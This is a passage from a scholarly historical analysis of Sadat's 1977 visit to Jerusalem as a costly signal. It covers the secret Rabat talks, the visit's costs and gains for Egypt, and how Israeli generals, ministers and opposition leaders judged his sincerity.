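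The most important of the meetings took place in Rabat on the night of 16 September. Dayan arrived in disguise and talked for four hours with Hassan Tuhami, Egypt's deputy prime minister, with King Hassan II of Morocco present. The Mossad's report is dated 18 October, before anyone in Israel expected a visit, and the Center for Israel Education has published an English version as *Dayan-Tuhami Meeting on September 16, 1977*. Tuhami said that the return of the occupied territories was the key to peace and a question of Sadat's survival. He said that if Begin accepted withdrawal in principle, the two sides could negotiate everything else, including security guarantees. He also said that Sadat could not shake Begin's hand while a single Israeli soldier remained in the territories. The king corrected him, saying that Sadat would meet Begin if Begin personally committed to talks based on withdrawal.

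Dayan gave no such commitment. He called himself Begin's emissary and said that any decision would need the approval of the government and the Knesset. When asked whether Begin would agree, he said, "Maybe yes. Maybe not." But he didn't rule out withdrawing from Sinai. He asked whether Egypt would let Israeli settlers in the far south stay on as foreigners under its sovereignty if Israel withdrew, and he said that Israel would find an arrangement with Egypt. An envoy who badly wanted a promise could have taken these remarks as one.

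Kassem concludes that Tuhami told Sadat that Dayan had agreed to Egypt's terms, and thinks Sadat may have decided to go to Jerusalem because he believed this. Two Israelis later gave accounts that partly support Tuhami. David Kimche, a senior Mossad officer who dealt with Morocco, wrote that Dayan handed Tuhami a three-line note offering all of Sinai in exchange for a peace treaty, open boundaries and normal relations. General Avraham Tamir also claimed that Dayan made the offer. Dayan's account contains no such promise, and his assistant Elyakim Rubinstein and Ben Elissar both denied that Dayan made one.

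Kassem believes Dayan, because Sadat never mentions a firm offer in any available record of his dealings with the Americans or the Israelis in late 1977 and 1978. Sadat would have had good reason to mention one in December, when Dayan met Tuhami again and proposed keeping the Israeli settlements in Sinai, with their own anti-tank guns and minefields. The fate of the settlements and the security arrangements were still under discussion at that meeting, according to the Israel State Archives' *Israel and Egypt open peace talks in Marrakesh, December 1977*. The rival accounts are not quite incompatible, since Dayan could have offered to return Sinai without offering to remove the Israelis living there. Even on Kimche's version, then, Israel had not agreed to leave Sinai completely.

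It is also unclear how far Sadat relied on Tuhami. King Hassan remarked that it was sometimes hard to tell whether Tuhami was quoting Sadat or giving his own thoughts. Hermann Eilts, the American ambassador in Cairo, said in Alterman's volume that Egyptians regarded Tuhami as a court jester. Tuhami came home from Morocco announcing that he had obtained Jerusalem, and even Sadat could see that this was unlikely. Sadat told the Americans that nothing had come of the contacts.

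Sadat therefore had some idea of how Israel would respond before he went. He knew that Begin wanted to meet him and that Dayan was thinking about a bargain over Sinai. In the separating condition, the contacts raised q, the chance that Israel would answer as he hoped. They did not change C, the cost of going, because no assurance from Dayan could protect Sadat from Syria or from an assassin. With the invented values used earlier, the gesture separates peaceful senders from deceivers when q is at least 0.30 and below 0.75. Talks like those in Rabat might have raised q above 0.30 and so made the visit possible. A firm promise of Sinai would have raised q above 0.75, where a deceiver would go as well.

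Sadat's beliefs matter more here than what Dayan said. Kenneth Stein, a historian who interviewed the American officials involved, writes in the same volume that Sadat expected Begin to answer the Knesset speech by announcing a withdrawal from all of Sinai. If Sadat was that confident, the trip looked less risky to him than it does in hindsight, which makes it weaker evidence of how much he was willing to lose. If he understood that Dayan had promised nothing, he gave up a substantial demand by coming, because Tuhami had told the Israelis in September that Begin must accept withdrawal before the two leaders could meet. Although Israeli ministers knew what Dayan had said in Rabat, they could not know what Tuhami had reported in Cairo.

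Sadat also had a quieter option. On 6 November, three days before his speech to the Egyptian parliament, the director-general of Israel's foreign ministry and a Romanian envoy were discussing a plan for Dayan to meet Tuhami in Bucharest.

Secret talks can reassure an enemy. Yarhi-Milo (2013), in *Tying Hands Behind Closed Doors*, argues that when a leader faces strong opposition at home, his private promises to an adversary are more believable because the adversary could expose him. She tested the argument on Richard Nixon's assurances to China in 1972 and on the Israeli talks with the PLO that led to the Oslo accord of 1993. The argument only partly fits the Rabat meeting. The two sides had agreed to keep the Americans out, but according to Ben Elissar each promptly told the Americans about the meeting because it did not trust the other. Exposure would also have embarrassed Sadat, but he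 could have disowned an envoy with Tuhami's reputation. He lost that option when he offered to go to the Knesset in person.

Sadat also had Carter's letter of 21 October. Carter reminded him of a promise to help at a crucial moment and wrote, in the extract printed by the Office of the Historian, "We have reached such a moment, and I need your help." Sadat first suggested a meeting in East Jerusalem of the Security Council's permanent members and all the parties, including the PLO. According to Kassem, Fahmy came up with this idea to divert Sadat from a trip to the Knesset that he was already considering. The Americans turned it down. The letter still gave Sadat a claim on Carter, and Alterman thinks Sadat went to Jerusalem convinced that Carter would not let the effort be in vain. That gave him some protection if Israel refused, but it did not protect his relations with other Arab governments.

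### The dangers people could see in November

Many people feared for Sadat's life. On 18 November Moshe Sharon, Begin's adviser on Arab affairs, warned that Sadat might be in danger during prayers at Al-Aqsa and proposed limiting the number of worshippers. A Palestinian gunman had killed King Abdullah of Jordan at that mosque in 1951, after the king had negotiated secretly with Israel. Eilts spent the evening of Sadat's departure with a group of Egyptians. Some were furious, some were delighted, and some were convinced he would be assassinated when he landed.

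Sadat had already taken a risk by going to Damascus on 16 November to tell President Hafiz al-Assad of Syria about his plan. Begin's invitation reached him a few hours before he left. His vice-president, Husni Mubarak, advised him to say nothing publicly about it until he was home, because otherwise "you may not come back". Assad could not talk him out of going to Jerusalem and was not persuaded that the visit would help to prepare for the Geneva conference.

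The main opponent inside the government was Ismail Fahmy, the deputy prime minister and foreign minister. Kassem describes how Fahmy first argued against the idea, then removed the Knesset passage from the printed text of the 9 November speech, and finally tried to persuade the Egyptian press to play down Sadat's remarks. He submitted his resignation on 15 November, and the government announced it on the 17th, according to the notes to the State Department's *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation*. When the prime minister offered to change Fahmy's mind, Sadat refused, saying he had done it too often. Sadat's press secretary told reporters in Jerusalem that Fahmy had resigned out of fear for the president's safety, according to the pro-Israel lobbyist Lenny Ben-David. Fahmy gave a different reason in his memoirs, quoted in Arab News' *1977* (2025), calling the initiative "an irrational move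 in a complicated and long game of peace".

Sadat named Fahmy's deputy, Muhammad Riad, to replace him, and Riad was out within hours. Kassem lists this as a second resignation, but Riad told Eilts that he had only asked for time to think, then heard that he had resigned from a post he had never accepted. Either way, Sadat flew to Israel with Boutros-Ghali as acting foreign minister, and foreign governments could see that the senior men in his foreign ministry would not go with him.

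The army mattered more to his survival. Fahmy had told Eilts that the war minister, General Abdel Ghani al-Gamasy, would resign too. Gamasy looked miserable when Eilts sat next to him on a helicopter on 17 November, and said he thought the president was wrong, "but I'm a soldier, and I will stay with the president". Sadat met officers and troops before he left to secure their loyalty, and the army supported him publicly. It was obeying him without necessarily agreeing with him, and an outsider could not have known how long that obedience would last.

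The reaction abroad began before Sadat took off. On 18 November the CIA described the trip as "breaking the Arab taboo". Libya broke off relations with Egypt, Iraq cancelled its ceremonies for the Muslim feast, and Syria declared a day of national mourning. Demonstrators marched in Beirut, Damascus, Baghdad, Aden, Tripoli and Algiers. Only Morocco, Tunisia, Sudan and Oman supported him openly. The Saudis, who gave Egypt a great deal of money, were annoyed that he had not consulted them, even though he had been in Riyadh shortly before his announcement.

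A leader planning another war would have needed the governments that Sadat was offending. In 1973 Egypt had depended on Arab money and had fought alongside Syria, whose attack on the Golan Heights occupied a large part of the Israeli army. Sceptics could reply that the partnership with Syria had already gone bad. On 22 October 1977 an envoy of Assad's had lectured Sadat on his duty as an Arab nationalist. Karawan (1994) recounts the episode in *Sadat and the Egyptian–Israeli Peace Revisited*, citing Quandt's history of the negotiations. But Sadat still had Saudi support, and it was valuable.

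### What the Arab states did

The first organised response did Egypt little harm. From 2 to 5 December 1977, Syria, Libya, Algeria, Iraq and South Yemen met with the PLO in Tripoli to condemn Egypt. Iraq walked out, and the others formed a front of "steadfastness". Egypt broke off relations with all five states, so Sadat was partly responsible for the largest diplomatic rupture of 1977. The front also removed him from the presidency of a defunct Arab confederation. Kassem calls such measures empty gestures that "imposed no real cost on Egypt". The Saudis calculated that they would have more influence over Sadat by supporting him than by opposing him, and for the time being they continued to support him.

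The first person killed was Youssef el-Sebai, a novelist who edited Egypt's leading newspaper, *Al-Ahram*, and had gone to Jerusalem with Sadat. On 18 February 1978 two gunmen shot him at a conference in Nicosia and took hostages. The next day Egypt sent commandos to Larnaca airport without Cyprus's permission, Cypriot troops fired on them, and fifteen of the Egyptians died. Sebai's death is the loss most directly connected with the journey, though Sadat himself was not the victim.

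Arab states imposed heavier sanctions only after Sadat had signed agreements with Israel. Their leaders met in Baghdad in November 1978, six weeks after the Camp David Accords, and agreed on measures to take if Egypt signed a treaty. They also sent a delegation to Cairo, reportedly with an offer of $5 billion a year if Sadat would abandon the accords, but he refused to receive the delegation. Egypt and Israel signed the treaty on 26 March 1979. Arab ministers met in Baghdad the next day, and on 31 March they suspended Egypt from the Arab League, moved the League's headquarters from Cairo to Tunis and called on members to cut off aid and diplomatic relations. Most members, including Saudi Arabia, complied, but Sudan and Oman kept their ambassadors in Cairo.

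By the time of the treaty, a fund set up in 1976 by Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar had lent Egypt most of its $2 billion. In 1979 the Gulf governments stopped new aid, withdrew from a joint arms industry based in Egypt, and left Egypt without the Saudi money that was to pay for fifty American fighter aircraft. But they didn't expel the Egyptians working in their countries, who sent home less than $1 billion in 1977 and more than $2 billion in 1979.

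Sadat claimed not to be worried. "The Arabs cannot isolate Egypt; they can only isolate themselves," he told people who warned him, according to an American diplomat whom Stein quotes. But he still wanted to reconcile with the Saudis. In his *Memorandum From the Ambassador to Egypt (Eilts) to President Carter*, Eilts describes carrying a letter from Sadat to Crown Prince Fahd during the Iranian hostage crisis, when Carter was seeking a thaw between Egypt and Saudi Arabia. The boycott failed, as Sadat had predicted, but only after his death. Jordan restored relations with Egypt in 1984, and the Arab League readmitted it in 1989.

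### What followed at home

In Egypt, Fouad Serageddin, a politician from the old liberal nationalist Wafd party, opposed the visit, as did the legal left-wing party and the writer Youssef Idris, who called it a humiliation of a victorious Egypt before a defeated enemy. Islamists came to regard peace with Israel as a betrayal of religion. Sadat responded to his critics in May 1978 with a referendum on rules that barred many of them from politics and journalism, and the revived Wafd dissolved itself soon afterwards. Mohamed Ibrahim Kamel, the foreign minister who had replaced Fahmy, resigned at Camp David in September 1978.

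In September 1981 the police arrested more than 1,500 people, including Islamists, leftists, Coptic clergy, journalists and former ministers. Sadat also withdrew the state's recognition of the Coptic pope. The treaty was one of the grievances behind the unrest, along with violence between Muslims and Christians, high prices, corruption and Sadat's increasingly harsh rule. Alterman writes that Sadat seemed to handle Egyptian politics less skillfully in his last years.

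On 6 October 1981 Sadat was watching the annual parade that celebrated the crossing of the Suez Canal in 1973. Members of the Islamist group al-Jihad, led by army lieutenant Khalid Islambouli, jumped from a truck in the parade and killed him and ten others, according to Arab News. The same article says that Sadat had in effect signed his own death warrant by making peace. Islambouli gave his interrogators three reasons for the killing: Egypt's laws were not Islamic, Sadat had made peace with the Jews, and he had persecuted Muslim clerics. Islambouli's brother was among those arrested in September. Peace with Israel was therefore part of the motive, but we cannot know whether the group would have killed Sadat without the arrests, or spared him if he had made the same peace through Geneva without going to Jerusalem.

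| Cost | Date | What it followed |
|---|---|---|
| Fahmy resigns, and Riad leaves within hours | 15–17 November 1977 | The decision to visit |
| Libya breaks off relations | November 1977 | The visit |
| Opponents meet in Tripoli, and Egypt breaks with the five states that attended | December 1977 | The visit |
| Gunmen kill Youssef el-Sebai, and fifteen commandos die at Larnaca | 18–19 February 1978 | The visit |
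| Kamel resigns | September 1978 | The Camp David Accords |
| First Baghdad meeting threatens sanctions | November 1978 | The Camp David Accords |
| Arab League suspends Egypt, and most members cut relations | From 31 March 1979 | The treaty |
| Gulf governments end official aid | 1979 | The treaty |
| Police arrest more than 1,500 opponents | September 1981 | Domestic unrest, with the treaty one grievance among several |
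| Al-Jihad kills Sadat | 6 October 1981 | The treaty, the arrests and the group's religious aims |

If Sadat had come home from Jerusalem and let the talks lapse, he would have avoided most of the losses in the lower half of the table. Only the losses in the upper rows came from the visit itself, and they are fairly light given the visit's reputation. But the visit was still risky when he decided on it, and an observer should judge it by the risks he faced then. In November 1977 he could not know that the army would obey, that the Saudis would keep paying or that he would leave Al-Aqsa alive.

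### What Egypt gained

The visit also brought Sadat some large gains, the first of them immediate. Millions of Egyptians cheered it, according to Kassem. Eilts found Sadat elated by his reception in Israel and his welcome back in Cairo, and reports in the telegram published by the Office of the Historian that Sadat called the trip his "greatest victory", greater than the October war. A government that controls the streets and the press can help a crowd to form, so the size of the crowds is weak evidence of what Egyptians thought. But it does suggest that Sadat lost less popularity at home than Fahmy had feared.

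The elation faded when Begin offered much less than Sadat had expected. By mid-January 1978, Eilts recalled, Sadat was so dejected that he talked about resigning. He had played what Alterman calls his primary card, the recognition of Israel, and had so far gained nothing in return.

Egypt needed money as well as land. In January 1977 the government cut subsidies on bread and other staples to satisfy its foreign lenders. Riots broke out across the country on 18 and 19 January, and about eighty people died. The government sent in the army and restored the subsidies. If Egypt made peace, it could stop preparing for another war over Sinai, foreign investors would have less to fear, and the United States might pay for a settlement it wanted.

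In 1977 the United States was already giving Egypt roughly $900 million a year in economic aid, as a result of Sadat's earlier turn away from the Soviet Union, and the amount hardly changed in 1978. The large increase came with the treaty, when the United States added $1.5 billion in military credits over three years. By 1998, Alterman writes, Egypt had received tens of billions of dollars, which it had used to modernise its army and bring electricity even to small villages. He also points out that nobody in 1977 could have foreseen rewards on that scale.

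The savings on defence are harder to measure, because Egypt was replacing its Soviet weapons with expensive American ones. Ahmed Fakhr, a retired Egyptian general who contributed to the same volume, writes that the new weapons let the army shrink. An American HAWK anti-aircraft missile needed about a tenth of the several hundred men required by the Soviet model he had served on. Planning changed even more. Before Camp David, every Egyptian map, exercise and intelligence report named Israel as the enemy, but afterwards the army planned to defend against an attack from any direction.

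### Whether self-interest spoils the signal

Lebow and Stein, in *Preventing War in the Middle East*, call Sadat's visit the most striking example of effective reassurance. A sceptic could answer that Sadat went to Jerusalem to recover Egypt's land, improve its finances and gain a richer patron, and that none of this shows goodwill towards Israel.

All of that may be true without weakening the signal. In the theory, a peaceful sender makes a costly gesture because he expects to gain from the response, so he need not be generous. Israelis needed to know whether Egypt would be better off keeping a peace than breaking it, not whether Sadat liked them. Self-interest was a more reliable reason than affection to expect Egypt to keep the peace.

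It matters which gains Sadat was after. A deceiver would have wanted Sinai as much as a peacemaker did, and probably more, since it would have put his army back on Israel's border. Lower military spending was worth a great deal to a peacemaker but very little to someone who meant to keep preparing for war. American aid fell in between. A deceiver could use it to rebuild his forces, but he would then depend on Washington for ammunition and spare parts, and Washington would probably cut him off if he attacked Israel. In Quek's terms, the aid and savings made the cost of the visit reducible, because they depended on keeping the peace.

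If Sadat expected the supportive crowds in Cairo, he risked less at home than it seemed, and Israelis should have judged the visit a less costly signal. They could also reasonably have concluded from the crowds that many Egyptians were tired of war, which was reassuring whether or not Sadat was sincere.

The claim that weakness forced Sadat to go does more damage to the case for the visit as a costly signal than the charge of self-interest does. If Egypt was so poor that any president would have had to seek a settlement, a president who planned to deceive Israel would also have gone to Jerusalem, to gain a few years to recover. Kassem writes that in the autumn of 1977 Sadat was under pressure from the army, the public and a growing opposition, part of it militant. Some scholars cited by Karawan explain the peace mainly by Egypt's economic dependence, although he notes that most writers give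 more weight to Sadat's personality. *Sadat and the Road to Jerusalem* also treats the visit as a gamble by a man who believed he was losing.

In the previous section's example, the visit raised an Israeli's belief that Egypt was peaceful from 0.20 to 0.71. Suppose he now decides that poverty raises the probability of the trip from 0.50 to 0.60 for a peaceful Egypt and from 0.05 to 0.20 for a deceiving one. His belief then rises only to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.16), or about 0.43, so he still thinks deception is more likely.

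However, Egypt's poverty might also justify a higher starting estimate that it wanted peace, because a country that can't afford bread subsidies can't easily afford a fifth war. If he starts at 0.40 instead of 0.20 and keeps the other new figures, he ends at about 0.67, almost where he was before. All these numbers are invented, but the example shows why "Egypt was weak" does not settle the argument. Weakness makes the gesture less informative, but it is also a reason to believe Egypt wanted peace before any gesture.

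Poverty pushed Sadat to break the deadlock, but he still had a choice about how to do it. Egypt's economy was also in serious trouble before October 1973, and that time he attacked. In 1977 he could have waited for Geneva, sent Tuhami to Bucharest, or sought another limited withdrawal through the Americans. These options were slower, and he may have been right that they would fail. Eilts, asked whether Sadat had been bluffing, said that Sadat was desperate because peace was slipping away over procedure. But all of these options were safer than flying to Jerusalem, and none would have angered the Saudis so much. The visit was a bigger gamble for Egypt than it would have been for a rich country, because Egypt was risking money it badly needed.

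Sadat's danger and losses were evidence of his intentions under the pressures of autumn 1977, but they did not show whether Egypt would still want peace once its weakness had passed. An Israeli could accept that Egypt needed peace in 1977 and still ask what it would want in 1987, with Sinai back, a modern American-equipped army and perhaps another president. Begin, his ministers and his generals had to judge how far the evidence applied to later years.

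## How Israeli leaders read the visit

After Sadat flew home, Israeli leaders had to decide whether Egypt wanted to end its wars with Israel, whether it would accept terms Israel could live with, and whether Israel should give up land. A minister might believe Sadat was sincere but think his terms impossible, or expect the terms to soften but still refuse to leave the West Bank. In the weeks after the visit, leaders changed their minds most about whether Egypt wanted to end the wars and least about giving up land, except perhaps in Sinai, where several had already been ready to bargain.

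### What they believed beforehand

Of the 1973 war's aftershocks, Israelis found it hardest to accept that Egypt and Syria had deceived them and that Israeli intelligence had failed to give warning, according to Brookings' *The Fog of Certainty*. All the generals who discussed Sadat's visit had served in that war, and some already suspected another trick. In September 1977, Gur complained on army radio that Egypt was repeatedly violating the interim agreements, as JTA's *Gur Says Armed Forces Strengthened* (1977) reports.

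Shmuel Gonen, who had commanded the Egyptian front when the 1973 war began, went further in a radio interview for Yom Kippur, saying that Israel was again swallowing the "bait" that the Arabs wanted peace, according to JTA's *Egypt Ignoring Latest Israel Complaints of Sinai Accord Violations*. He said the Arabs had spread stories before the last war about a rift with Moscow and a shortage of spare parts, and were now spreading stories about aircraft without engines. He did not believe Egypt's conflict with Libya was real either. Because Gonen treated each sign of Egyptian weakness as part of the deception, no such sign could reassure him.

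Israelis could also have learned the opposite lesson from 1973. Yossi Alpher served in Israeli intelligence from 1965 to 1981. In *We Downplayed the Signs of Peace, Then Downplayed the Signs of War*, published in The Cairo Review, he writes that Israel's leaders foolishly belittled Sadat's peace feelers before the war, and that Israeli intelligence missed or dismissed the signs that he would attack.

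Begin had thought since at least the mid-1970s that Egypt would be the first Arab country to make peace, according to his aide Ben Elissar, who says in Alterman's volume that Begin told him so. Dayan had been far more doubtful. *The Role of Trust in Israeli Peace Negotiations* (Golan 2017) cites cabinet records from June 1967 in which Dayan called it safe to talk about conditions for peace, since the Arabs would not agree to a settlement anyway. In about 1974 he said he would keep Sharm al-Sheikh, the point in southern Sinai that commands the Straits of Tiran, if he had to choose between it and peace.

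Rabin cared less about the place. As prime minister in June 1975, he told the Americans that Israel wanted to stay there only "until we see a commitment to peace that is solid". If he changed his mind about Egypt's intentions, he could also change his mind about land, at least in southern Sinai.

### Gur and the General Staff

Gur warned in an interview with the newspaper *Yediot Aharonot* that Sadat's offer might be a smokescreen for Egyptian war preparations. He gave the interview the weekend before it was published, when a visit still seemed a long way off, according to JTA's *Begin Offers Sadat Choice of Two Dates to Address the Knesset*. It came out on 15 November, a few hours before Begin issued his formal invitation, and some people took it for an attempt to sabotage the visit. Weizman was furious that his chief of staff had not consulted him. He told the Knesset that Gur had no justification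 for speaking at such a time, called him back from holiday and reprimanded him, but did not dismiss him.

At that point Sadat had only talked about coming, so Gur had little reason to think him sincere. Gur also had to consider that Israel might lose a war if he trusted a false offer, but only some time or goodwill if he doubted an honest one.

The views he and his colleagues held after the visit are a better test. The General Staff met to discuss it on 22 November, the morning after Sadat left, according to Ynetnews' *Hours after Sadat visit, IDF generals questioned Egypt's intentions*, which prints extracts from the minutes. The army's own summary, IDF Archives' *Egypt's President Sadat visit in Israel, November 1977*, dates the meeting to 21 November and reports that the generals could not agree whether the visit was a brilliant ruse or a valid enterprise.

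Gur was still sceptical. He told the meeting that the one practical order he had received after the Knesset speeches, from the defence ministry, ministers and many Knesset members, was to prepare for war. Translations differ on what he was to prepare. The Jerusalem Post's *Defense Ministry reveals new details on Sadat's historic visit to Israel* has "the brigades", but Ynetnews and the army's archive both refer to the units that keep the war reserve stores, a much milder precaution. An officer who put the chance of another surprise attack at only one in ten would still have wanted those stores ready.

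Several generals scrutinized the wording of Sadat's speech. Herzl Shafir, who commanded the southern front facing Egypt, noticed that the last of its five points promised only to end the state of war. Moshe Levi of Central Command complained that Sadat had not said a single word about peace. He must have meant in that point, because Sadat had spoken of peace throughout the address. Avigdor Ben-Gal of Northern Command called the exchange in the Knesset a dialogue of the deaf.

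But Ben-Gal did not conclude that Sadat was lying. He called Sadat's arrival a breakthrough and thought it was the only flexibility anyone had shown. In the Jerusalem Post's version, he also called it a sincere step rather than propaganda. He blamed Begin for answering it with a speech that offered nothing. Rafael Eitan, the deputy chief of staff, pointed out that Israel had direct negotiations for the first time in its history and proposed trying them to see what came of them.

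Shlomo Gazit, the head of military intelligence, admitted that he knew very little about the private conversations. He wondered whether the visit was a ruse, but he thought Sadat had shown courage by telling the Arab public, Israelis and the rest of the world that he meant to live beside Israel. Gazit also said that Sadat had stressed his yearning for peace because he knew how sensitive Israelis had been about casualties since 1973. Sadat would have had reason to do this whether he sincerely wanted to reassure Israelis or was trying to get them to lower their guard.

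Weizman gave the generals his own view about a week later. He thought Sadat was unhappy with the state of his army and did not want to lose what he had gained. Sadat had reopened the canal and a million Egyptians had moved back beside it, so Weizman did not expect him to rush into another war. He added that the man who had started the 1973 war could start one again. A new war would have endangered the homes along the canal, which gave Sadat some reason to avoid one. That was already true before he came to Jerusalem, so Weizman was partly using the visit to reinterpret evidence Israel already had.

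### The ministers who talked to Sadat

Begin and Sadat first talked in Sadat's suite at the King David Hotel on the night he arrived. Begin proposed that, whatever else happened, the two countries should settle their problems peacefully, and Sadat agreed. Ben Elissar considers this the most important meeting of the process until the treaty.

Begin had publicly welcomed Sadat's promise of no more war, and the cabinet minutes show that he was sincere. On 24 November Begin, his deputy Yadin, Weizman and Dayan told their colleagues that they thought Egypt genuinely wanted an agreement, according to the Israel State Archives' summary of the meeting. Begin and Yadin added that this was only as far as they could tell.

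Israeli leaders were less confident about the kind of agreement Egypt wanted. On 20 November Dayan asked Sadat whether by peace he meant a peace treaty. Sadat said absolutely not, and that he meant peace according to the UN Charter. Ben Elissar cites this answer to explain why the government did not expect Sadat to sign a full treaty, even though it believed his promise not to fight.

The ministers found Sadat more accommodating about the Palestinians in private than in public. When they discussed whether he should meet Palestinians from the occupied territories, he told Begin that as a guest he would leave the choice to his host, and he ended up meeting a group of conservative notables friendly to Jordan. Weizman told the generals that Sadat said different things face to face and was not really interested in solving the Palestinian question. This assessment encouraged ministers who hoped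 for a separate peace, but it may have been wishful thinking, because Sadat was polite and had many reasons not to quarrel over his list of visitors.

Dayan changed his tone more than once. Before the visit he told the cabinet that a summit could not replace Geneva, and a few days later he said that if there was the slightest hope of a separate peace, Israel should respond at once. After the visit he was the most cautious of the ministers. At a press conference on 23 November he said that Sadat's promise depended on a complete Israeli withdrawal and that Sadat had kept open the option of war. He warned against letting down Israel's guard, saying, "God forbid that we attach operative significance to the Sadat statement." JTA's *Cabinet Meeting Reaffirms Importance of Sadat's Visit* reports that when a reporter asked how this fitted with Begin's praise for the same promise, Dayan told him to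 ask Begin.

Dayan's warning was harsher than Sadat's statement to the press two days earlier that the two countries should settle their differences by talks whatever happened. But it was consistent with what Dayan told the cabinet the next day. He could believe that Egypt wanted an agreement and still expect it to consider fighting if it failed to get one.

He also ruled out any Israeli gesture in return. He argued that it would only make trouble for Sadat with the other Arabs, who would see it as a reward for a private deal. He did not explain why Israel could not make a gesture to all its neighbours at once.

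Weizman, who was known as a hawk, changed his position the most. In May 1977 Sadat had called him a warmonger in conversation with Eilts, the American ambassador. Weizman was using a cane because of a leg ailment, and when they met he delighted Sadat by saluting him with it. Within days Weizman told *Yediot Aharonot* that Israel must not miss this opportunity, according to JTA's *The New Reality in the Mideast*. Begin wanted time to think before he took the next step, according to the same article.

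### The Labour leaders

The Labour party had governed Israel for almost thirty years until that summer, and its leaders had fought two wars against Egypt in the previous ten. Shimon Peres, who now led the opposition, recalled ten years later that the Egyptians coming off the aircraft looked to him like people from the moon, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Events Fail to Live Up to Sadat's Initiative* (1987). He distinguished the speech's setting in the Knesset and its dignified manner, which was tolerant of Israel, from its political content, which he said contained nothing new. He called the speech hardline on the whole. He told Sadat in the Knesset that they disagreed but would find a compromise or a third way that neither had thought of yet.

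Sadat's speech did not disappoint Rabin, who had not expected him to abandon known Arab positions in public. On 21 November Rabin admitted that he did not know what was happening behind the speech. Four days later he listed practical reasons for Sadat to want peace: Egypt's poverty, the deadlock over procedure, fear of another war, and annoyance that the Americans seemed to be paying more attention to Syria. But he told Sadat that, having been chief of staff in 1967, he could not accept a settlement that would make a future chief of staff plan Israel's defence from the same borders.

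Golda Meir, who had distrusted Sadat's canal proposal in 1971, told him in November 1977 that Israel was ready to compromise on all fronts if it got security guarantees. She still refused a Palestinian state and wanted to settle the Palestinians' future through a peace with Jordan. Her tone was warmer than in 1971, but her offer was not necessarily a change of policy, since Labour's programme already allowed for returning part of the West Bank to Jordan.

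Another Labour leader, the former minister Yigal Allon, had said before the visit that "if he comes" Sadat would have to explain an old remark about sacrificing a million soldiers. A newspaper also asked Abraham Melamed, a lower-ranking member of the National Religious Party, what he would say to Sadat. Melamed replied that he wanted to be convinced that Sadat really wanted peace. After the speeches, he said that Sadat had talked about peace, which was what mattered, and that Begin should have come closer. Shoufani's survey of the press includes both of Melamed's remarks but few other before-and-after pairs, so it can't be used to count how many members changed their minds.

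### The address and the action

Moshe Shamir, a novelist who sat in the Knesset for Begin's party, was one of many members who disliked the speech. He complained that Sadat had repeated all the extreme Arab demands. But he also said that "Sadat's address was not like his action", meaning the visit itself.

Shamir was right to treat the journey and the speech differently. Sadat had reason to demand full withdrawal whether he wanted peace or meant to deceive Israel, because either way he needed to keep what Arab support he could. In the earlier example, the journey raised an Israeli's belief that Egypt was peaceful from 0.20 to 0.71. Suppose he thinks a peaceful Sadat would give a hardline speech with probability 0.90 and a deceiving one with probability 0.80. Hearing the speech then raises his belief only to about 0.74, with the slight increase because a deceiver who wanted Israel to relax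 might have spoken more gently. These numbers are invented too, but any pair of similar probabilities would change his belief only slightly.

The speech was better evidence about Egypt's terms, but some Israelis discounted it too. *Haaretz* reported that part of the public thought both leaders had been inflexible for the benefit of audiences elsewhere, while others said openly that they had expected more. Liova Eliav, a member of the Knesset, was not disappointed. He thought the most important thing in the speech was its full and unambiguous recognition of Israel within its 1967 frontiers.

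Israelis also criticised Begin's reply, and in Shoufani's reading Begin disappointed them more than Sadat did. One commentator in *Haaretz* found Sadat very inflexible but Begin worse, because Begin's speech was banal. Another, in *Davar*, heard a violent tone in Begin's speech and accused him of exploiting the Holocaust. Israelis who thought Sadat had come to trick them would have had less reason to mind that Begin gave him so little.

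### Why beliefs about land hardly moved

On 21 November every Zionist party in the Knesset told Sadat it would not return to the 1967 borders or accept a Palestinian state. Three days later the cabinet met for the first time since the visit. Ministers from Yadin's party, the Democratic Movement for Change, pressed for an Israeli initiative, and the justice minister, Shmuel Tamir, argued that the timing mattered. The cabinet decided to change nothing, and Begin said Israel's position on the Palestinians had not changed.

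Some ministers were more flexible in private. JTA's *Sadat's Visit Had Impact on Cabinet* reports that both moderates and hardliners now believed Sadat was sincere, and that three Liberal ministers and two from the National Religious Party privately indicated that they favoured compromise on the West Bank. Yadin and his three colleagues favoured it publicly. Even Zevulun Hammer, a minister close to the settlers' movement Gush Emunim, called for "new thinking". But ministers risked little by saying such things off the record, and the report does not establish what each had thought before the visit. Yadin's party, for one, already had territorial compromise in its programme.

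The visit made a bargain over Sinai seem closer. *Maariv* reported on 20 November that the government planned a large withdrawal and would ask to stay only where security or shipping required it, perhaps by leasing Sharm al-Sheikh or sharing it with Egypt. Aharon Yariv, a former head of military intelligence, suggested giving Egypt sovereignty while Israel leased some areas for fixed periods. If Sadat's account to Eilts is accurate, Weizman told Sadat before the Camp David talks that he had advised Begin that Israel did not need its Sinai settlements for security. It is unclear how much of this flexibility was new. Dayan had already discussed a Sinai withdrawal with Tuhami in September, and Begin gave up the whole peninsula only a year later.

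Sadat's sincerity mattered much less to the argument over the West Bank. Begin claimed the territory as part of the Jewish homeland and would have done so however peaceful Egypt was. Rabin and Meir worried about an attack from the east or a Palestinian state, and Sadat had no power to rule out either.

Shmuel Schnitzer, a columnist in *Davar*, made this point most bluntly. He argued that Sadat could no longer promise peace on behalf of the Arab world because much of it had denounced him. Sadat was asking for concessions on all of Israel's borders but could offer peace on only one. Schnitzer wanted Israel to widen the split between Egypt and the other Arabs further. If he was right, the Arab anger that made the visit such a costly signal from Egypt also made it a poor reason for Israel to leave the West Bank or the Golan Heights.

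Moshe Nissim of Likud did not accept the visit as proof of peaceful intent. He quoted the proverb "Respect him and suspect him" and said he would believe Egypt was ready for peace only when it agreed that Israel could not live within its pre-1967 boundaries. For Nissim, a peaceful Arab leader was by definition one who gave up the claim to all the land, so no journey could have convinced him, however dangerous it was.

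### Toughness and a free gift

Some Israelis believed that Sadat wanted peace and concluded that Israel should concede less. Geula Cohen, a Likud member of the Knesset, said that his coming while Begin was prime minister "proves it doesn't pay to be moderate". Labour politicians objected to Begin getting the credit because they thought their own firmness had brought Sadat to Jerusalem. The columnist Yoel Marcus traced the visit to 1973, when Israeli troops crossed into Egypt, and quoted Kissinger as having said that this left Sadat "chilled to the bones". Gur took a similar view after leaving the army, saying in an interview in JTA's *The Basis for Changing Attitudes* that he had no doubt Israel's growing military strength was one of the reasons for the visit.

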